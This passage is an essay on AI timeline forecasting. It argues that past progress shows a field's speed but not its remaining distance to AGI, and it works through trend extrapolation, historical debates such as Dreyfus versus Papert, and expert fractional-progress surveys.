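# Why past progress does not show how far a field is from a distant goal

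## Progress made, speed and remaining distance

Technological forecasting is the practice of estimating when a field of research or engineering will reach a goal, such as a fusion power plant that sells electricity, the proof of a famous conjecture, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters usually choose a progress measure, which is a quantity that tracks the field, such as a speed record or a test score. They plot its past values against time and continue the curve into the future. This method, called trend extrapolation, gives a fair idea of where the measure will stand in a given year, as long as the trend holds. To estimate when the field will reach its goal, a forecaster must also know how high the measure has to go, and nobody knows this for the most ambitious goals.

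The arithmetic is the same as for a journey:

time left = remaining distance / speed

Remaining distance is the further progress needed to reach the goal, in the units used to measure progress. Speed is the progress the field makes per year. A forecaster can calculate speed from the record of past progress, but not the remaining distance, because the record covers only progress already made.

Suppose a crew is building a road between two towns 150 kilometers apart. It has built 10 kilometers a year for ten years, so the remaining 50 kilometers should take five more. This estimate can be wrong only if the crew's speed changes, for example because it hits hard rock or buys better machines.

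Now suppose the same crew has again finished 100 kilometers in ten years, but is building toward a mountain pass that no one has surveyed. At that speed, the crew will arrive in two years if the pass is 20 kilometers beyond the end of the asphalt, and in two hundred years if it is 2,000 kilometers beyond. The crew's record fits both cases equally well. Measuring the finished stretch more carefully would give a better estimate of the crew's speed, but not of the remaining distance. Another year of work without reaching the pass would show only that it was not within the next 10 kilometers. Without some further assumption, the 100 kilometers already built are no reason to think the pass is either near or far.

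Disputes about AI often consider only speed. One side points to rapid gains, the other to signs of a plateau, and both take the answer to settle whether human-level AI is close. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from the time when o1 was OpenAI's newest model, likens this to arguing over whether a boat on a lake is a speedboat or a rowboat. It proposes a speedboat on the Pacific instead, very fast and with a very long way to go. The essay is right that speed cannot settle the question, but its claim about distance is harder to defend. Nobody has charted the distance to human-level AI as sailors have charted the Pacific, so AI might already be most of the way there.

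### Linear and exponential progress

The road grows linearly, gaining the same amount each year. Many technical measures grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over equal periods. The table shows two quantities that both start at 1. One gains 1 a year and the other doubles every year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
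| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 10 |

The count of doublings climbs as evenly as the road does, and a logarithmic scale makes use of this. Equal distances on such a scale stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lie at equal intervals and exponential growth becomes a straight line. The time-left formula then works as before, if the forecaster counts the distance in doublings:

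time left = log₂(goal / present level) × doubling time

Here log₂ is the number of doublings from the present level to the goal. A measure that starts at 1 and doubles every year takes ten years to reach a goal of 1,024. After five years it is at 32, about 3 percent of the goal, although half the time has passed. An observer who looked only at the 3 percent would badly overestimate the time remaining.

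Exponential growth also changes how much an unknown distance matters. If a measure that starts at 1 might have to reach either 1,024 or about a million, the wait is about a thousand years or a million at one unit a year, but ten years or twenty with yearly doubling. Errors in the growth rate add up with each doubling. Twenty doublings take twenty years at one a year, and fifteen if each takes nine months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) similarly warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the predicted dates a great deal. Two centuries of yearly doubling would mean two hundred doublings, more than almost any physical quantity could undergo, so a very late arrival after a period of exponential growth usually means that the growth slowed down or that the measure did not capture the goal.

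The best-documented exponential growth in AI is in compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) combine three yearly growth factors from roughly the past decade. Each year, the computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. "Effective compute", which combines all three factors, therefore grows about tenfold a year, and at that rate would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. They caution that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

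Even a perfect forecast of compute would not show how much ability that compute will produce. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for three years of growth that multiply compute by a thousand. If returns diminish so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability, ability rises by three of those increments. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it also multiplies by a thousand. They also consider a faster course, in which AI speeds up AI research and the growth rate keeps rising. They expect that limits of some kind would eventually bend this curve into an S shape, but the point at which those limits would start to slow growth is unknown.

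### Where the goal lies on the scale

How much an extrapolation is worth depends mostly on how the goal relates to the measured scale.

Sometimes the goal is a known point on the scale used to measure progress. This is common with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, runs one that measures a system's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete, in human working time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The best system was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, so the remaining distance was about 2.4 doublings. The median expert chose 2030, the median member of the public 2037, and the median superforecaster (someone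 with an outstanding record at forecasting) 2028. Since anyone could calculate the distance, they can only have disagreed about speed. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which left about 1.4 doublings.

In other cases the goal is at an unknown point on the scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's first model placed this goal on METR's time-horizon scale, and its forecasters had to decide how long a horizon it would require. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the required time horizon from three years of work to one. New measurements can confirm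 or refute the change in speed, but the change in distance rests on judgment. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, the shorter required horizon alone brings the arrival forward by about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a change of similar size.

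The goal may also not be on the scale at all. Second Thoughts imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing and then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. These medals don't show that it will soon win everything, because none of these sports involves an opponent, a teammate or physical contact with another athlete, and the robot can only carry out plans that its makers programmed in advance. Skiing faster brings it no closer to winning at tennis. Critics of AI use the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from such early medals that the robot is on its way to becoming an all-round athlete. The medals don't show that this goal is far off either. The robot's makers might need forty years to teach it to react to an opponent, or they might do it by next season with a single good idea.

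Forecasters do not always know which of these cases they are in. The AI Futures Project came to doubt where it had placed the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to that goal, or even whether any finite one does. The project has since looked for other scales and now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

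Doubts of this kind are typical when a goal is open-ended, meaning that nobody fully knows what it requires until someone has reached or nearly reached it. Even an exactly stated goal can be open-ended. A mathematical conjecture may fit on one line, and any expert can recognize a correct proof of it, but no one can list the ideas the proof will need before it exists.

### AGI and AI timelines

The open-ended goal that receives the most forecasts is artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, requires only that a system perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system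 that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar level of AI will arrive, usually given as a probability for each year. Sarma and colleagues note that government officials want timelines to set policy, investors to allocate capital and laboratory leaders to plan research. Mistakes in either direction can be harmful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

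Current forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast among users of the forecasting website Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, for a version of AGI that is easier to reach than most. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May, and the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it happens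 after 2065.

Some of this spread comes from wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Timing also explains some of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered half a year before METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and Lifland and colleagues name that estimate as the largest single reason for their new dates.

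The remaining disagreement is about where the goal lies. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's finding is about automating AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt a later step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that matches top experts at virtually everything. They doubt it because it may require data from outside AI laboratories, which takes time to collect. METR measured nothing relevant to that step, so its finding should not change anyone's view of it.

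Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a reason for caution about predicting a long wait. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected too little. Todd's own figures for a mere "continuation of trend" were also too slow.

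## The argument that past progress leaves the remaining distance unknown

The reasoning about the road crew and the unsurveyed pass applies to any goal at an unknown point on the scale. In full, it has five steps:

1. The time left depends on a field's speed and on the remaining distance.
2. The record of past progress shows the speed and the position the field has reached.
3. The same record would have come about wherever the goal lay beyond that position.
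4. Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses gives no reason to prefer one to the other.
5. The record therefore rules out only goals that the field has already passed. It leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the last two steps exact. Let R be the record, and let D₁ and D₂ be two possible positions of the goal, both beyond the present one. Then

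P(D₁ | R) / P(D₂ | R) = [P(R | D₁) / P(R | D₂)] × [P(D₁) / P(D₂)]

The left side is the odds between the two positions after someone has seen the record, and the last bracket is the odds before. The middle bracket is the ratio of the record's probability under one position to its probability under the other. It follows from step 3 that this ratio equals 1, so seeing the record does not change the odds.

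Suppose an engineer initially thinks the pass is equally likely to be at kilometer 50, 120, 400 or 2,100. After traveling 100 kilometers without finding it, the engineer can rule out kilometer 50, and the probability of each other location rises from a quarter to a third. A pass 20 kilometers ahead and one 2,000 kilometers ahead have become more probable by the same factor, so the engineer's beliefs about the remaining distance still come from the starting probabilities.

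### When the record does reveal the distance

Step 3 carries most of the weight, and it fails when a theory ties the field's present position to the goal. Spaceflight had such a theory before it had spacecraft. Two hundred years ago, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, nobody could have argued convincingly whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with Earth's gravity. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a formula that makes the comparison:

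mass with fuel / mass without fuel = e^(v/u)

Here v is the speed the rocket must gain and u is the speed of its exhaust. A low orbit around Earth takes about 7.9 kilometers per second, and the best common chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometers per second. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, the rocket must weigh about six times as much with fuel as without. For planets of the same density, orbital speed grows in proportion to diameter, so the ratio would be about 36 on a planet twice as wide as Earth and about 1,300 on one four times as wide. Brooks gives the largest of these planets as an example where chemical rockets might never be enough. Decades before a rocket reached orbit, anyone with the formula could work out how far existing rockets were from doing so.

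No such formula connects compute or test scores with AGI. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) instead presents a framework on which AI is already halfway to AGI and the remaining work is mostly ordinary research and engineering. Researchers can list the abilities that AGI requires and score AI on each, but to infer the remaining distance from the score, a forecaster would also have to know how hard the missing abilities are.

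Past progress is also informative if it includes a sign that appears only near the end. Tunnelers who hear the drills of a crew coming from the other side know that they are close, though they could not know this from the length of tunnel they have dug. They know what the sound means because other people have finished tunnels. There are no earlier cases of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, made this point in 2017 about AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a world-class player at the board game Go. Someone who had watched a thousand Earths develop AI might have found that this victory reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we have watched only one Earth, and it has not yet reached AGI.

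A field's past may also be loosely related to its future. If fast early progress on a problem tends to be followed by fast later progress, it makes a short total distance more probable. But only the histories of other problems can support the claim that problems in general behave this way.

### The first-step fallacy

Critics of AI first used the argument against optimists. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen the problems of machine translation first-hand, called the inference from early success to eventual success the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known early critic, was still developing the idea in 2012. He argued that people who reason this way have already assumed that the last step will succeed like the first. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the optimists to someone who claims that the first monkey to climb a tree was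 making progress toward a Moon landing.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the point in 2021, when she described four fallacies that she saw behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the assumption that narrow intelligence, such as skill at one game, lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which leads people to treat each narrow success as a step toward general intelligence. She argued that they repeatedly fail to anticipate the obstacle of common sense, and she did not predict when it would be overcome.

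Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to a monkey climbing a tree toward the Moon contains two claims. The first, which repeats the five-step argument, is that the monkey's height in the tree does not show that the Moon is within reach. The second is that trees do not lead to the Moon at all. The joke works because listeners know how far away the Moon is and roughly how tall trees grow. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI, so the comparison assumes the distance that is in dispute.

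Hubert Dreyfus defended the stronger claim. In the 1960s he divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that digital computers could handle only two of them. If he was right, success in one area brings no progress toward the others, and it makes no sense to ask how much further progress on the same scale would reach human-level AI. The five-step argument does not support this view, because a record of progress is equally likely whether a continuum or a gap lies ahead.

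Dreyfus himself saw that past failures cannot prove a gap either. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he discussed a report by the mathematician James Lighthill that recommended cutting off British funds for AI research. Lighthill had argued mainly from past disappointments, blaming many failures on the explosive growth in the number of combinations a program must search. Dreyfus objected that optimists could easily reply that better programs might soon prune the search.

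### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Papert (1968) had already rebutted Dreyfus's own explanation of the failures at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Papert separates three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that there is a limit somewhere to what computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs had achieved.

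The AI researcher Seymour Papert readily granted that computers have limits, since neither they nor people can draw a round square. But a limit matters to research only if someone can state where it is. One of Dreyfus's arguments concerned betting on a horse race, where the result may depend on anything, even whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has quarreled with the owner. A machine that leaves out some of these factors will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that the same is true of any person who is not superhumanly well informed. The example may show that no machine is infallible, but it does not show that machines must fall short of ordinary human ability.

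In response to the claim that the field had stagnated, Papert asked how Dreyfus measured progress. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of early work published in 1963. Dreyfus had also drawn gloomy conclusions from a robot that took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that its makers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easy to write programs for, and that they had cut the time tenfold while Dreyfus's paper was in press. Dreyfus also had not asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

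The dispute over the third claim was mainly about chess. Dreyfus had claimed that digital computers could not master chess, and had written that current difficulties suggested "the boundary is near". While another of his papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Either possible response weakened his theory. If he dismissed the program because it was no world champion, then his boundary was above the level of most human players and not near in any useful sense. If he admitted he had been wrong about chess, then the kind of evidence he had used to locate the boundary was unreliable.

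Dreyfus's forecasts have held up poorly. He expected major advances in the harder areas to require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. But the digital computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the leading AI systems of 2026 also run on digital computers. Dreyfus also had doubts about translation, where AI came close to human quality almost a decade ago, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The optimists misjudged the distance too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

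Papert's expectations have a mixed record. He thought that a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and that shortages of money and talented people held the field back more than any absolute limit did. The enormous growth in spending on compute fits that view well. But he also called it romantic to expect intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organizing machines, yet today's leading systems are neural networks, whose connections start out random and take shape in training.

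The success of these networks is relevant to Dreyfus's stronger claim. One general method of training now produces systems that translate, write software and prove theorems, so these activities are less separate than his four areas implied. This success does not show whether the abilities that AI still lacks lie on the same continuum.

### Recent arguments that AGI is far

Around 2020, Brooks compared deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to the engines that made airplanes possible, and reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Airplanes transformed the world, but no amount of improvement would have flown one to the Moon. That took rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks added that we do not yet know how deep our "gravity well" is, meaning how hard human-level intelligence will be to reach.

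Brooks clearly states here that the distance is unknown, yet he concludes that the goal will stay out of reach "for a long, long time". An unknown depth cannot support that conclusion, because the well might be shallow. By his own account, he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert does. Elsewhere he simply states his belief that most of the necessary work on AI lies ahead, and he acknowledges that he held his view before he found the analogy. The history of flight does not favor a very long wait either, since astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years after the first powered airplane flight. Brooks did make one firm prediction, that a century of improvements to the basic design of current AI would not be enough. Only a few years of that century have passed, and deep learning is still improving.

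Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, had a more specific reason for comparing AI to a speedboat on the Pacific. OpenAI's o1 could sustain a long chain of reasoning, an ability that required a new training method and not just larger models. Newman inferred that AGI would probably need more such breakthroughs, and that researchers might recognize what was missing only when they reached the limits of current methods. He called this suggestive, not proof. Even if he is right, how long AGI takes depends on how many breakthroughs it needs. OpenAI released the first version of o1 a year and a half after GPT-4. At that pace, three more such advances would take less than five years, and thirty would take forty-five.

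Newman's later *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* identified sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, as part of what was missing. He contrasted a teenager, who learns to drive in under a hundred hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. He also cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which people work out a rule from a couple of cases. He suspected that "sample efficiency" was a crude term for many different abilities. If so, an AI that masters the puzzles may still be slow to learn driving, and naming the gap does not show how much work it would take to close.

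Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor picture the history of AI as a ladder of generality, on which each step lets computers handle a wider range of tasks. In 2024 they wrote that an unknown number of steps remained before AI could do any economically valuable job as well as a person. They added that researchers on each step had been "terrible" at predicting how much further existing methods would go and when the next step would come. Their wording fits the evidence well because it allows for one remaining step or twenty.

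Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) went further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They considered researchers "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors. They had also found many more unsolved research problems than they had realized. A longer list of known problems raises the minimum work left, but a single idea may solve several of them, and other problems may not be on the list yet.

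By July 2026 Narayanan had partly changed his view of self-improvement. In his keynote at a machine learning conference, he accepted that it might soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to verify. He still saw "a very long way to go" to humanlike AI, and named creativity as one of several barriers. Language models seemed to him nowhere close to the great flashes of insight that connect unrelated fields, except possibly in narrow areas of mathematics. He called these views hypotheses that needed testing. His team had begun one such test, giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that researchers had already worked on without yet publishing their results. Those researchers could then judge how creative the agents were.

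Narayanan also warned that the term "AGI" covers several goals at different distances. Similarly, explorers far out at sea can use one name for Hawaii, but they need names for the separate islands as they approach. He thinks AGI may already be here if it means being capable of a wide range of economically valuable tasks, but that humanlike AGI is far away. An earlier essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, describes a hypothetical system that would meet some definitions of AGI even though it could not learn new skills from experience without further training.

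Narayanan also has a reason to expect slow progress that does not depend on past progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss his view that many systems can learn only from failures in real use. Developers must wait for those failures to happen, and the public may not want to be the test subjects. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the Second Thoughts blog, contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have needed many years of field trials. This kind of argument can support a claim about distance because it identifies the remaining work and explains why that work takes time, but it applies only to abilities that AI cannot acquire in a laboratory.

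It also led Narayanan to propose a test. According to a participant in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. His keynote suggests he was not yet persuaded. His team had found that the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over roughly two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he said, an agent could be general-purpose, automated or fit for high-stakes work, but not all three.

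### The same argument against skeptics

In 2017 many AI researchers held that AGI was decades away and that work on its dangers could wait. Yudkowsky replied that they could not know AGI was that far away. They would have to know which discoveries were still missing and how hard each would be to make, and people rarely understand that much until the last one has been made. He predicted that after the next breakthrough nobody would know how many more the field needed, and forecasters would be about as uncertain as before.

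An estimate of the time remaining can reasonably stay the same as the years pass. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls, however many have already failed, even just before the roll that succeeds. If the missing insights arrive with as little warning, a well-informed forecaster may give the same estimate every year until AGI exists.

Yudkowsky also argued that experts who feel sure a goal is far away often mean that they do not see how to reach it, and that this feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi both badly misjudged the prospects of inventions that they themselves completed within three years. Most experts know less than the people closest to a breakthrough, so they underestimate how much of the problem has already been solved.

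Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked how many years back one must go before a single graduate student with current tools could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The usual answer was about five years. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy, so their difficulty now is little evidence of how hard the same work will be in ten years.

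At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One chose Winograd schemas, short puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60 percent, and the panelist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 percent within two years. The forecast held, but programs reached about 90 percent in 2019, soon after the two years ended.

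These observations weaken confident predictions of a long wait, but they do not make a short one more likely. Suppose a problem takes sixty years to solve and looks hopeless until the last two. In 50 of the 58 hopeless years, the solution is still more than ten years away, so a skeptic who says "not within ten years" will usually be right. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. Stories of famous inventors who were wrong about their own work leave out everyone who was baffled and never found a solution. But the sixty-year example does not settle the matter for the skeptic either, because nobody can tell in advance whether a problem will take sixty years or six. Yudkowsky thought that the best forecasters had probably said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along. His practical advice did not depend on AGI being near. Borrowing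 a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he wrote that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today.

He thought some successes were more informative than others. When AI masters an impressive task, either the field has advanced or the task was easier than people thought. The first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so early successes look like more progress than they are. Deep Blue's victory, he argued, mostly showed that a computer can win at chess with techniques made for chess. AlphaGo relied on more general methods, and he took it as evidence that existing techniques would go further than he had expected, though he did not infer a date from it. How a system succeeded can therefore matter more for judging the remaining distance than the fact that it succeeded.

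Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI's approach to remain open to dispute until it arrived, and so far they have. AI has advanced far beyond AlphaGo, yet forecasts still range from next year to the second half of the century. But he also thought that predicting AGI in ten years would become respectable only when the signs were blatant, very shortly before it arrived. Serious forecasters now routinely predict AGI within ten years. Either AGI is near, or such forecasts became respectable earlier than he expected.

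## Asking experts what fraction of the way they have come

A record of progress does not show how much distance remains, but people who have worked on a problem for decades may have some sense of it. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson proposed asking researchers with at least twenty years in one subfield of AI what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. A forecaster then assumes that the subfield will cover the rest at the same speed.

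Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes going back to a conference on probability methods in the field, where the question of how far it had come arose. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27 percent of its descriptions true and 8 percent relevant to the main events. Hanson guessed that his own area had come 5 to 10 percent of the way in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that if this was typical, AI probably had at least a century to go at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

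The calculation takes one line. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in t years, the whole distance takes t/f years, so

time left = t/f − t = t(1/f − 1)

If experts say their field has come 5 percent of the way in twenty years, the goal is 380 more years away at the same rate, while an answer of 10 percent puts it 180 years away. These estimates differ by two centuries, yet hardly anyone could say with confidence whether a field is 5 or 10 percent of the way to something that does not exist yet.

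This is the road crew's formula in another form, because 1/f − 1 is the remaining distance divided by the distance covered. An expert who answers "5 percent" estimates that the remaining work is nineteen times the work of the past twenty years. The formula only converts this estimate into years.

Asking experts still has some value. Researchers know their own subfield better than they know AI as a whole, and they may have seen obstacles that no progress measure records. Hanson also asked them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could redefine the field around whatever had gone well and report great progress.

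### Two surveys with very different answers

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson put his question to about fifteen people at conferences, talks and private meetings. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists their answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The table shows five of them, with the date Hanson's division gives for each.

| Researcher | Asked in | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Implied date of human level |
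|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Wendy Hall | 2013 | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Claire Cardie | 2013 | Language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language processing | 10% | 2196 |

Cardie and Kautz judged the same subfield three years apart, and their answers imply dates for reaching human level that differ by a century. Kautz and another researcher, Boi Faltings, said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable) had already reached or passed human level twenty years before.

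In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts calculated a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI across all these answers. A reply of 5 percent in 2012, such as Mitchell's, gives this figure because it implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020. A reply of 4 percent would have given 472 years, and one of 6 percent 305.

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from its level then to the level at which software would have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, leaving out those that put an area at 100 percent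 or more. The median implied wait was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

The same researchers also estimated directly when human-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing. Their median was 40 years from 2016, which is again 2056. The match could be luck, because other wordings of the direct question gave less consistent results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the same sensitivity to wording in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose forecasts shifted greatly depending on whether they chose a probability for a given year or a year for a given probability.

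Much of the gap between 372 and 36 years comes from whom each survey included. Hanson asked only people with long careers, and he suggested that AI Impacts sort its respondents by experience too. The answers of the 69 respondents with less than ten years in their area implied a median of 24 years from 2020. The median was 86 years for the 38 with ten years or more, and 142 for the eight with at least twenty. Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the implied time clearly rises with experience.

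Hanson's formula can give a longer wait for veterans than for newcomers even when they agree about everything, although veterans might also be harder to impress. Suppose a progress measure doubles every five years, stands at 16 today and must reach 64. Two doublings remain, so the wait is ten years. A researcher who joined five years ago, when the measure was at 8, has seen it cover 8 of the 56 points from there to the goal, and the formula gives 30 more years. A colleague who joined twenty years ago, when it was at 1, has seen it cover 15 of 63 points, and the formula gives 64. Both estimates are too long because they average in earlier years, when the measure rose more slowly, and the veteran's average includes more of those years.

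In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. Of the nine people in Hanson's survey who gave a view, four reported acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown. Even modest changes of pace matter over such long periods. If a field covers 5 percent of the distance in twenty years and each later twenty-year period brings twice as much progress as the one before, the remaining 95 percent takes about 66 years instead of 380. If each period brings half as much, the field never gets past 10 percent. AI Impacts therefore thought that its estimates were too long if the acceleration continued, and that the veterans' longer estimates were more suitable if the recent speed was temporary.

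AI Impacts also had to assume when progress in subfields would add up to human-level AI, and it chose the point when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson expected a longer wait, because a broadly capable AI probably needs human-level ability in most subfields. AI Impacts mentioned that success in a few subfields might be enough, and that some necessary subfield might not exist yet.

### Counting equal steps or equal multiplications

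Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most thorough reply to Hanson, drawing on interviews with his fellow researcher Carl Shulman. He began with the example of a savings account in which one dollar grows 10 percent a year, reaching $1 billion after 217 years and $10 billion after 241. A saver who has $1 billion and measures progress in dollars is a tenth of the way to $10 billion. Estimating the total time by dividing 217 years by a tenth gives about 2,170 years, which is about nine times the actual total, because the last nine-tenths of the money takes only 24 years to accumulate.

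A saver who measures progress in tenfold increases is a tenth of the way to $10 billion at $10, because getting there from $1 takes ten such increases. The account reaches $10 after about 24 years, so Hanson's formula gives a total of about 240 years, which is very close to the correct figure. The formula works in this case as long as the saver measures progress on a logarithmic scale.

With real data, it is seldom so clear which scale fits. Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI will have automated remote work by the time the chipmaker Nvidia takes in $20 trillion a year. For some time after early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue rose by about $20 billion every quarter. At that rate, revenue would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, but it would take only seven or eight years if it kept growing at the company's longer-term percentage rate.

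Using a logarithmic scale does not by itself mean that a goal is near. If Mitchell was already measuring progress in equal multiplications when she said 5 percent, then nineteen more periods like the last one remain, and 380 years is the correct answer. The respondents did not say which scale they had in mind, so Xu needed a separate argument that the long waits were implausible, and he based it on compute.

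Researchers had not made their 5 percent of progress with constant resources. The compute available to them had grown roughly a thousandfold over the same twenty years. Anyone who extends the rate of progress "at current rates" also extends, on this view, the growth in resources that produced it. Xu carried both of its main components forward for 372 years:

- The world economy grows 3.5 percent a year, so the money available for the largest training run rises by a factor of about 10⁵.
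- The price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, so each dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much.

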